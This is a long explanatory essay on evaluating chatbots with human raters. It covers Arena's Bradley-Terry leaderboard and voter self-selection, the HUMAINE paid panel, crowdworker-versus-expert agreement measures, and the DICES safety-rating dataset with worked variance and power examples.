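A simple win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates each competitor's strength from the record of who beat whom. Each model i has a positive strength π (the Greek letter pi), and

probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The estimated strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable.

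Suppose that model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 75 of 100, and A and C never meet. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set C's strength to 1. B's strength is then 3, because 3/(3 + 1) is 75%, and A's is 4.5, because 4.5/(4.5 + 3) is 60%. These strengths also predict that A should beat C in 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, of votes. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale of chess ratings by taking the logarithm to base 10 and multiplying by 400. On this scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 191.

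The formula doesn't account for who votes. Suppose that software developers cast 60 of the 100 votes between A and B, and that 70% of them preferred A, compared with 45% of everyone else, which gives the 60% in the example. If developers are only 10% of the public, A's share among the public is 47.5%, which would put A 17 rating points behind B instead of 70 ahead. With an error of 12.5 percentage points, even a million votes from this mix of people would have an effective sample size, in Meng's sense, of only about 16 random votes.

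More votes make Arena's leaderboard more representative only if they come from the kinds of people who were missing before, though Arena tells visitors that more votes make it more "reliable and representative".

### Who the volunteers are

The published voting records identify people only by a scrambled code derived from their network address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted about 492,000 such codes behind 1.8 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024, an average of fewer than four votes each. On the pairs of models they analysed, the most active 1% of codes accounted for 22% of the votes.

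Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) say in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the voters lean towards developers, and the prompts are consistent with this. Puzzles and maths problems are common, and one published set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. This evidence is indirect, since many non-developers also like Star Trek.

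The mix of voters has also changed. Prompts in Russian rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A leaderboard that pools votes from several years therefore combines the preferences of different groups, in proportions that depend on when each group discovered the site.

The French government's version of Arena, which opened to the public in October 2024, also relies on volunteers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that 89% of its data is in French. The site requires no account and offers no payment, rankings or badges. It doesn't collect users' age, occupation or education, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid putting visitors off. As a result, the team cannot weight the votes to match the French population or tell whether one group of users accounts for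 a model's high ranking.

Termignon and colleagues say that their users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that their outreach through schools and other institutions reinforces this. Education and science account for about 32% of topics. A national digital-skills programme that uses the site was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026, which could change the mix of voters again.

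Professional work is scarce on compar:IA because users know that the team may publish their prompts. The team also suspects that visitors to such sites often type short, simple prompts to see what a model will do, instead of bringing a task they need to finish. Consistent with this, when Singh and colleagues removed duplicates from about 197,000 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to one developer's models, they eliminated about a fifth of the prompts. Termignon and colleagues treat their own leaderboard as indicative and meant mainly for exploration and education.

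### Voters who grow harder to please

Volunteers' standards can change even when the models do not. Chen and colleagues selected 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site presented and ran the models. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

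This could have happened because the same people became harsher or because harsher people arrived, and Chen and colleagues found signs of both. Among codes that appeared over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Among first votes, it rose by 1.25 points for each month later the voter arrived. The trend remained after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, but the records contain no text, so the researchers could not check whether people were asking the same questions.

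The order of the models was much more stable. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. Chen and colleagues' own Bradley-Terry scores count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, so more of these votes pull the scores closer together without favouring either model.

A ranking from volunteers can therefore stay valid when their standards change, even if the change makes their satisfaction figures useless for comparisons over time. A company that tracked only how often Arena voters rejected its chatbot would have concluded that an unchanged product was getting worse. Chen and colleagues correct for this by measuring the monthly trend on other fixed models and subtracting it, which reduced the average trend for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

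The effect on the general public is unknown. Votes from people who had already voted at least ten times rejected both answers more often than other votes in the same month, by 2.56 percentage points. If experience makes people harsher, occasional users are probably easier to please than Arena's regulars. Alternatively, harsher people may be more likely to keep voting.

### Which models the volunteers see

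Visitors vote voluntarily on models that Arena chooses. Singh and colleagues found that in early 2025 Arena showed some models far more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Unequal exposure alone does not bias Bradley-Terry scores, because the method accounts for opponents' strength. It mainly makes the scores of rarely shown models less precise.

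Retiring models is a more serious problem when voters and prompts change, because a retired model keeps a score based on the visitors and questions of its own time. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues shifted the prompts from one type of task to another and withdrew one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed in. Arena has said that it will mark retired models clearly.

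The two sides also disagreed about private testing, in which a developer tries several versions of a model on Arena and publishes only the best. Part of the winner's lead may then be luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena answered that the margins of error overlap, and that the advantage shrinks as new votes come in, to about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. New votes reduce this kind of luck but not the effects of self-selection. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics work for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and Arena earns money by evaluating models for AI companies.

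### HUMAINE's paid panel

PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was an earlier attempt to collect preferences from a broader sample. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, rated the answers and filled in a questionnaire about themselves, so researchers could link preferences to personal characteristics. HUMAINE covers only two countries but has more than fifteen times as many participants.

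Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 participants through Prolific in the United States and the United Kingdom, paid them £9 an hour, and had them compare 28 models. They set up 22 demographic groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

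These groups overlap. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belonged to three of them and could do the task once for each, at full pay every time, and also return for later rounds. The study collected 119,890 judgements, five per comparison, which makes about 24,000 comparisons. The 22 groups had at least 1,848 comparisons each, which adds up to more than 40,000, so many comparisons must count towards more than one group, and the groups are not 22 independent samples.

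HUMAINE participants picked their own topic and typed into a single box, which sent each message to two anonymous models at once. They had to continue for at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. On Arena, about 86% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed followed a single prompt. After the conversation, HUMAINE participants chose a winner or a tie on task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, trust and safety, and overall. Another AI model checked for low-effort messages, and the fewer than 1.6% of participants who received three warnings had to leave the study.

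The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model by giving ties a probability of their own and by making room for the voter:

advantage of i over j = (θ_i − θ_j) + (1/√3) × (u_i − u_j)

Here θ (theta) is a chatbot's general strength on a logarithmic scale, and u is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The factor 1/√3 keeps this sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. The statistical model is hierarchical: it estimates how much groups typically differ and uses this to pull uncertain adjustments towards zero, so a handful of odd votes in one group cannot produce a large effect. Finally, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments, weighting each group by its share in the census, which is a form of post-stratification.

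Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 was second, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. This ranking covers an earlier generation of models, as Arena added a version of Gemini 4 to its leaderboards on 30 September 2026.

Rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

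Some of this movement must be random error. With 28 models and two in every comparison, each model had an average of only 130 to 190 comparisons per group, and small errors can move a model several places when scores are close. But models' ranks moved only half as much across ethnic or political groups, which were about as large as the age groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect of age.

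### What the weights leave out

Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena for relying on self-selected, anonymous users, and their results lend this criticism some support. If Arena's voters are mostly young, a model like Magistral will do better there than it would among the public, and there are no published voter ages to correct the error. HUMAINE's results can be corrected for age, but its participants are also self-selected.

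HUMAINE's weights adjust only for age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that gender, education and socioeconomic status are missing. The weights also leave out AI use and expertise, which probably matter more for a ranking of chatbots. In the AIMS survey, experience with AI was far more common in the Prolific sample than in the Ipsos one.

A 70-year-old participant in HUMAINE has registered with Prolific, an online platform, and chosen to spend about 15 minutes comparing two chatbots. The weights make this person represent people of the same age who have never used a chatbot. If the differences between age groups come partly from experience with AI, older people on Prolific will resemble younger users more than other people their age do, and the real difference between age groups would be larger than 2.8 places. HUMAINE did not include AI use in its analysis, so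 its results cannot show whether this is the case.

The model also adds the three adjustments together, so it assumes, for example, that being over 55 changes preferences by the same amount for Conservative and Labour supporters. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption on how often people declared a tie. Particular combinations of traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair of traits. Part of that variation is noise, because some combinations had few observations, such as black supporters of Reform UK, with 26.

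All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and so gains if researchers see paid panels as the answer to Arena's faults. They have released the data and code, so outsiders can try other weights. A stronger test would give the same comparisons to people recruited at random, including some who rarely or never use chatbots.

### A ranking for the public and a ranking for experts

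Volunteers bring practice with chatbots and prompts of their own, which a paid panel may lack. HUMAINE's participants also chose their topics, but they had to think of one because the study paid them to have a conversation. An AI model classed 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. Health was the most common subject, followed by sport. Arena's prompts include many tests and riddles but also real work, especially in the ordinary chats that it now converts into comparisons.

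HUMAINE's method better supports general claims about which chatbot people in the US or UK like for everyday conversation, because its researchers know enough about participants to correct for age, the trait that changed ranks most. Its participants are adults willing to chat with an AI for pay, so the results are weaker evidence about people who avoid the technology. Arena's overall ranking better describes what practised enthusiasts prefer on the questions they bring to the site.

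The two kinds of sample sometimes agree. Fradkin and colleagues used Arena votes to estimate which of ten models the average user would like best, and it was Gemini 2.5 Pro, HUMAINE's winner too. They also estimated that another model would suit 53% of users better. The average favourite is still a reasonable choice, because answers from each user's own best model would beat its answers only 55% of the time.

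Expert users need a different ranking, and the best evidence for this comes from the data company Scale AI. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons by contributors to the company's projects and took each contributor's profession from their CV. Profession affected which models people preferred, even when the prompts were on the same topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models in the analysis higher than other users did.

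Experts also ask different questions. About 61% of medical professionals' prompts and 51% of legal professionals' prompts in their own fields were highly difficult. Doctors and nurses asked about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people asked about sleep and exercise.

In Scale's data, health professionals wrote only 11% of the health questions, and legal professionals wrote fewer than 4% of the legal ones. A health or law leaderboard made by selecting such users' votes by topic would therefore mostly reflect laypeople's preferences.

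Arena has tried to meet the need with separate rankings for expert prompts and for prompts it associates with particular occupations. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert ranking with the general one, using data from December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, with 1,460 and 1,465 points. On the hardest prompts from expert users, they scored 1,545 and 1,440. By the chess formula, a 105-point gap means that Opus 4.5 should win about 65% of the time. A hospital or law firm that relied on the general ranking would have missed this difference. But the two rankings differ in both prompts and people, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to expert judgement and how much to harder questions.

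Scale's analysis separates the two better because it holds the topic constant, although experts may still ask harder questions within a topic. Its experts were also self-selected, since they had signed up as contributors to an AI company and could skip any vote. Software engineers who avoid AI, or are too busy to judge it, are probably as scarce among them as on Arena.

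## Crowdworkers and experts rating the same AI-generated text

Experts ask harder questions than crowdworkers do, so to compare only their judgement, researchers can have both groups rate the same texts. They have done this with short stories, news summaries and supportive messages, and the two groups' ratings differed widely each time.

### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two raters give the same score can mislead. If two people each call 90% of texts "good" at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Agreement coefficients correct for this:

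agreement = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The result is 1 if the raters always agree, about 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Weighted kappa compares two sets of ratings. It usually measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The chance level is the average squared difference when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other. In this invented example, an expert and four crowdworkers rate four chatbot replies from 1 to 5.

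| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Weighted kappa with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Worker A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Worker B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Worker C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Worker D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.86 |

Worker A differs from the expert by one point on two replies, so the average squared difference is 0.5. The chance level is 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/3.5, or 0.86. Worker B never contradicts the expert's ranking but uses only the top of the scale, which lowers kappa to 0.30. A low kappa can therefore mean that two people disagree about which texts are better, or only that one of them rates more generously.

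Krippendorff's alpha uses the same formula but allows any number of raters and missing ratings. It calculates the chance level from all raters' scores pooled together, so generous or strict scoring lowers it more. Worker B's alpha with the expert is only 0.21. Alpha can be negative even when two raters put the texts in the same order. If an expert gives four texts 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a crowdworker gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2, alpha is −0.47.

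No fixed value separates good agreement from bad. The most useful yardstick is how well experts agree with each other on the same items.

### Empathy in 200 conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 200 text conversations in which one side describes a problem and the other offers support. People wrote the supportive messages, but researchers ask similar questions about chatbots' replies. Fifty conversations came from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own questionnaire, and the four questionnaires had 21 components in total, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice.

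For three of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues reused ratings that earlier researchers had collected from crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and the freelancing site Upwork. For the fourth, they recruited 150 people on Prolific. Between one and eleven crowdworkers rated each conversation, and the researchers averaged their scores. The three experts were co-authors of the study: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three rated every conversation, using the same questions as the crowdworkers.

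The table gives weighted kappa for six of the components, with the median of the three expert pairs in the first column.

| | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
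| Stays on topic | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Median of all 21 components | 0.58 | 0.33 |

There were only four components on which crowdworkers agreed with the experts at least as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Three of these were warmth, staying on topic and fluent language, which most readers can judge without training. The fourth was whether a reply showed understanding, in one questionnaire whose wording the experts interpreted in different ways.

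Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 components. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions. For example, one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions, and another thought it encouraged them to say more.

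The experts' standard was objective enough for others to apply. Ratings from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' at a median of 0.60, but unlike most of the crowdworkers, it had a guide to empathic communication and three examples with expert scores.

### Four criteria for 1,600 summaries

The gap was wider for SummEval, a collection of news summaries that Fabbri and colleagues published in 2021. Sixteen AI systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three people with a background in summarisation research followed the same instructions to rate every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (how well the sentences build on each other), consistency (whether the summary sticks to the facts in the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content).

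In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the median crowd score and the median expert score. As a baseline, they compared each expert's scores with the median of the other two experts' scores.

| | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 |
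| Consistency | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The negative alpha values may partly reflect different uses of the scale. The experts' median score was 4 or 5 for about 90% of summaries on consistency, and exactly 5 for 86% on fluency. The crowd's scores were more spread out, and their most common score was 4 on every criterion. When nearly all the expert scores are at the top of the scale, a slightly stricter rater can easily get a negative alpha. This happened to Gemma 3, an AI model that Haldar and colleagues tested as a judge. Its alpha with the experts on fluency was −0.38, although its ranking of the summaries was positively correlated with theirs.

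The coherence result is more worrying. The experts rated about half the summaries 4 or 5 and the rest 3 or lower, so there was plenty of variation to detect. The crowd seems to have detected almost none of it, with an alpha of 0.02.

Checking agreement among the crowdworkers would not have revealed this problem. SummEval reported an initial alpha of 0.49 among crowdworkers and 0.41 among experts, so the crowdworkers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did, but they applied a different standard from the experts. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they did a second, corrective round.

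### Why crowdworkers and experts differ

One reason crowdworkers and experts rate the same text differently is that crowdworkers may lack knowledge of the field. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI answer to a medical question, which a layperson may judge on tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it reflects how urgent the problem is. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers are suitable for simple labels but not for tasks that require knowledge of a field. Most of the paper's authors work for Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations around expert panels, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

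Rating summaries of football news requires no professional knowledge, but raters still have to check each summary against the article. One SummEval article describes a pundit mocking a footballer who came on as a substitute late in a 0–0 draw. In the AI's summary, the pundit comes on and the footballer scores. The experts gave this summary 1 for consistency but 3 for fluency. Someone who only skimmed it would notice the awkward sentences and could easily miss the false claims. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam's survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge the form of a text more than its content.

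Crowdworkers may also form one overall impression and use it for every question. Haldar and colleagues tested this by treating a group's scores on two criteria as if they came from two raters. Among crowdworkers, the average alpha between criteria was 0.45, with pairs ranging from 0.36 to 0.57. Among experts, the average was 0.05. The experts' scores for coherence and relevance were correlated, as were those for consistency and fluency, but the two pairs were almost unrelated. Four crowd scores for the same summary may therefore largely reflect a single impression.

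Paying per task gives people a reason to hurry. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) paid workers $0.20 to read a story of up to 150 words and rate its grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. Someone who spends two minutes on each story earns $6 an hour. One worker typically took 13 seconds, earning about $55 an hour. Mechanical Turk had recorded an average of 360 seconds for this worker, because people could accept several tasks at once and the timer kept running on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues instead estimated times from the gaps between submissions. On average, about 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds.

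People on Reddit wrote half of the stories, and GPT-2, a 2019 model whose stories often made little sense, wrote the other half. Workers who saw only one kind of story gave both kinds similar average scores, even when the researchers admitted only experienced workers from English-speaking countries. English teachers told the two apart. Workers rated the human stories higher when they saw both kinds side by side, so part of their difficulty was having nothing to compare a story with. The teachers also found the task hard, spending longer on GPT-2's stories and agreeing less about them.

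### What averaging removes

Averaging several crowdworkers reduces the effect of one person's haste or bad mood. It does not help with a mistake they all make. Suppose that crowdworkers as a group rate a text 0.8 points higher than experts would, and that individual scores vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 1 point. If k crowdworkers rate the text independently, the typical error of their average, measured against the experts, is

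√(0.8² + 1²/k)

This gives an error of 1.28 points for one crowdworker, 0.92 for five, 0.82 for 25 and 0.80 for a thousand. As with self-selection, adding people does not remove the bias. It only makes the estimate of crowdworkers' opinions more precise, when the researcher wants to know what experts think.

If crowdworkers' bias is the same for every text, experts can rate a small sample and the researcher can subtract the difference from the crowdworkers' ratings. This doesn't work if the bias varies between texts, for example if crowdworkers overrate friendly but dismissive messages and judge blunt ones correctly.

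The SummEval results fit this pattern, since each crowd score was already the median of five people's ratings. In the empathy study, the crowd's average also mostly agreed less with the experts than the experts did with each other.

### When the lay reader is the right judge

Expert ratings are the wrong standard if the target population is the general public. In one of the four empathy datasets, the people who had described their problems also said how the replies made them feel. On the six components with such answers, the crowd agreed with them at a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. A company that wants its chatbot's users to feel understood should therefore be cautious about replacing lay raters with communication experts.

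Kumar and colleagues warn that this result may come from how raters used the scale. The people who had asked for support mostly chose scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness, and crowdworkers were generous too. As with worker B, how closely raters match in generosity can change kappa without any change in how they rank the replies. A rank correlation would help by showing how well each group ranked them.

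Different questions about the same text may also need different judges. If a summary's readers are members of the public, a lay sample can judge whether it is easy to follow, because that depends on the readers. But whether the summary contradicts the article is a question of fact, and most raters can get it wrong if they read carelessly.

### Experts who disagree

Experts do not always share a standard, but replacing crowdworkers with a single expert assumes that they do. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals on six criteria, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Three of the experts came from language-technology research and six from the IT industry.

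Lin and colleagues had a language model predict the scores that nine experts gave to proposals. Without any information about the experts, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the model with details of each expert's background. Adding the expert's own description of how they scored proposals made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that their standards differ and change over time. This evidence is indirect, because it compares experts with a model instead of with each other. The experts also wrote their descriptions after scoring the proposals, so they may have misremembered their reasons.

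Written standards can help experts agree. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior specialists, turned their reasoning into detailed rules and had two other experts apply them to AI answers about the news. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the quality of cited sources, and 0.72 for neutrality. This shows that experts can apply the rules consistently, but interviews with different specialists might have produced different rules.

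Averaging experts' ratings hides any disagreement that comes from their different professional views. A study with one expert cannot detect such disagreement, and a study with three can detect it only roughly.

### Selecting crowdworkers with a test

Some crowdworkers are much more careful than others, and a qualification test can identify the careful ones. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) began with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied instructions and examples, then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria. To qualify, they had to pass an attention check and differ from the researchers' answers at most once. Despite their approval records, 62 workers failed the attention check.

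Only 26 workers passed. They moved on to a longer task, rating 40 summaries, which 12 completed. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

In the final task, workers judged how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the 12 selected workers finished it, and their ratings were more consistent (alpha of 0.53) than those of 276 workers who had not taken the test (alpha of 0.08). Grouping these unscreened workers in fives and taking each group's median raised their alpha only to 0.19.

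Consistent ratings can still be wrong. On 50 questions that both groups answered, the correlation between the selected workers and the experts was 0.03 (95% interval −0.61 to 0.65), which is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not guarantee correct ratings. Researchers who want to use crowdworkers in place of experts need to check them against a larger set of expert answers, preferably from the same task.

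### Practised users as detectors of AI writing

Experience with AI can matter even when raters have similar formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers through Upwork to decide whether articles were written by people or AI. They used 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and the other half were AI-generated counterparts with the same titles and subtitles.

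Four of the nine participants had never used AI models or didn't use them for writing. On the first batch, they identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human articles as AI, so they did little better than guessing. Their confidence still averaged 4.03 on a five-point scale. The other five used AI daily or weekly and had used it for writing. They identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones as AI. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote misclassified one.

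Russell and colleagues call these five people "experts", although they had no training in detecting AI text. Most were editors, proofreaders or writers, but three of the four unsuccessful raters also worked with text, one as a writer and another as a copywriter and tutor. The fourth used AI every day, but not for writing. With only nine people the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the experts' success came from practice in writing with AI rather than from a writing job or general AI use.

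The researchers chose the five frequent users for their results, so the study does not show how well frequent users do on average. One had stood out in a pilot with five raters. The researchers then recruited ten more people who edited AI text, used AI often and had a background in writing or editing. Five of them failed a test on five difficult articles, and the researchers dropped another who scored below 90% on the first batch. The 92.7% therefore comes from articles used to select the raters. The other four batches are better evidence because the researchers had already chosen the group when it rated them, and its majority vote was wrong on only one of those 240 articles.

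The majority vote worked so well because the five raters looked for different clues and made different mistakes. One noticed names that AI models often choose, another noticed quotations that sounded unnatural, and a third treated informal language as a sign of human writing. The third rater found at least 86% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% in the fourth, which came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. In the fifth batch, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid typical signs of AI writing, and this rater found none. The other four outvoted this rater on nearly every article, but a study that relied on this rater alone would have needed to repeat the test for each new model.

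## How many raters and how many items: the DICES safety ratings

After deciding what kind of people to recruit, researchers have to decide how many should rate each item. AI studies usually use three to five. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had more than 100 people rate each of 350 chatbot conversations. Later researchers have used their data to work out how many ratings a study needs.

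### The conversations and the raters

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a dataset of 1,340 conversations, each at most five turns long, that comes mainly from Google Research. People were instructed to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and raters then judged its last reply. Many attempts failed. For example, *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models simulate people's answers, reproduces a DICES conversation in which the chatbot merely tells someone that they don't have to talk to it.

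| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Excluded for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 (104 after exclusions) |
| Conversations per rater | Some | All 350 |

In DICES-350, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

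Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that the raters were paid contractors, and the consent form mentions outside vendors who supplied anonymous rater IDs. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues wanted ten raters for each of the 12 combinations of three age bands and four ethnic groups. They did not quite achieve this balance, and 49 of the final 104 raters belonged to Generation Z, the youngest band. Equal groups are good for comparing groups, but the average rating from all 104 raters, who had agreed to read offensive conversations for pay, does not estimate what Americans think.

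Aroyo and colleagues collected so many ratings to compare demographic groups and to let other researchers draw smaller samples and see how much the results vary. In one conversation, for example, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. If a researcher had picked three of these raters at random, there would have been only a 63% chance that at least two had said "unsafe", so the majority label would have depended heavily on which raters were picked.

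Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Because the groups are so small, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Even 104 ratings give only a rough idea of how two groups differ on a single conversation, and five ratings would include only about one person per group.

### Statistical power

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size, if that difference exists. A study with 50% power misses a real difference of that size half the time. To plan for power, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter to them and collect enough data to have a good chance of detecting it, often 80%. If they skip this step and find no difference between two systems, they cannot tell whether the systems are equally good or the study was too small. Card and colleagues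 warned in 2020 that underpowered experiments were common in language-processing research.

Adding an item, a rater or a rating tends to raise statistical power, but each by a different amount.

### Variance from items, raters and everything else

A simple additive model treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is positive for a conversation that most people rate highly, and the rater effect is positive for a rater who tends to give high ratings. The residual covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or one person's reaction to a particular conversation. Homan and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to DICES and found that the rater and the conversation alone accounted for about 59% of the variation in ratings.

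A system's mean score averages over all the items, all the raters and all the residuals in the study. The average of independent random draws has a variance equal to the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws, so

variance of mean score = item variance / items + rater variance / distinct raters + residual variance / total ratings

This assumes that the number of ratings is the same for every item and the same for every rater. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is the square root of the result.

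In the following invented example, the item variance is 0.5, the rater variance 0.3 and the residual variance 1.0. Every design uses 1,000 ratings.

| Design | Item part | Rater part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 5 ratings each, 10 raters | 0.0025 | 0.0300 | 0.0010 | 0.18 |
| 200 items, 5 ratings each, 200 raters | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each, 200 raters | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.05 |
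| 10 items, 100 ratings each, 200 raters | 0.0500 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.23 |

The first two designs have the same items and the same number of ratings per item, and cost the same if the researcher pays per rating. But with ten raters, one unusually strict person affects a tenth of the data. If the system's true score is 0.2 points above a pass mark, the study with ten raters has a power of about 19% to show this, and the study with 200 raters about 81%. Asking the same ten people to rate more items would hardly help, because the standard error can't fall below 0.17 with only ten raters.

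An analyst who treated the 1,000 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.04 for either study. For the study with ten raters, that is less than a quarter of the true figure.

A large number of raters can also be misleading if a few of them supply most of the ratings, as often happens when participants choose how much to do. If ten of the 200 raters supplied half the ratings and the other 190 shared the rest equally, the rater part would be as large as with 38 raters who all did the same amount, and the standard error would rise to 0.11. Researchers can prevent this by limiting how many items each person may rate.

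When a study compares two systems, it helps to have the same people rate both. A rater who is equally generous to both then doesn't change the difference between the systems' scores, and only a rater's preference for one system still affects it. This is especially useful when researchers can recruit only a few experts.

The formula covers only random error, not bias that all the raters share. In DICES-350, the raters' majority verdict differed from the label given by Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Chance can explain little of this gap, because each conversation had more than 100 ratings.

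### Simulated studies with a fixed budget

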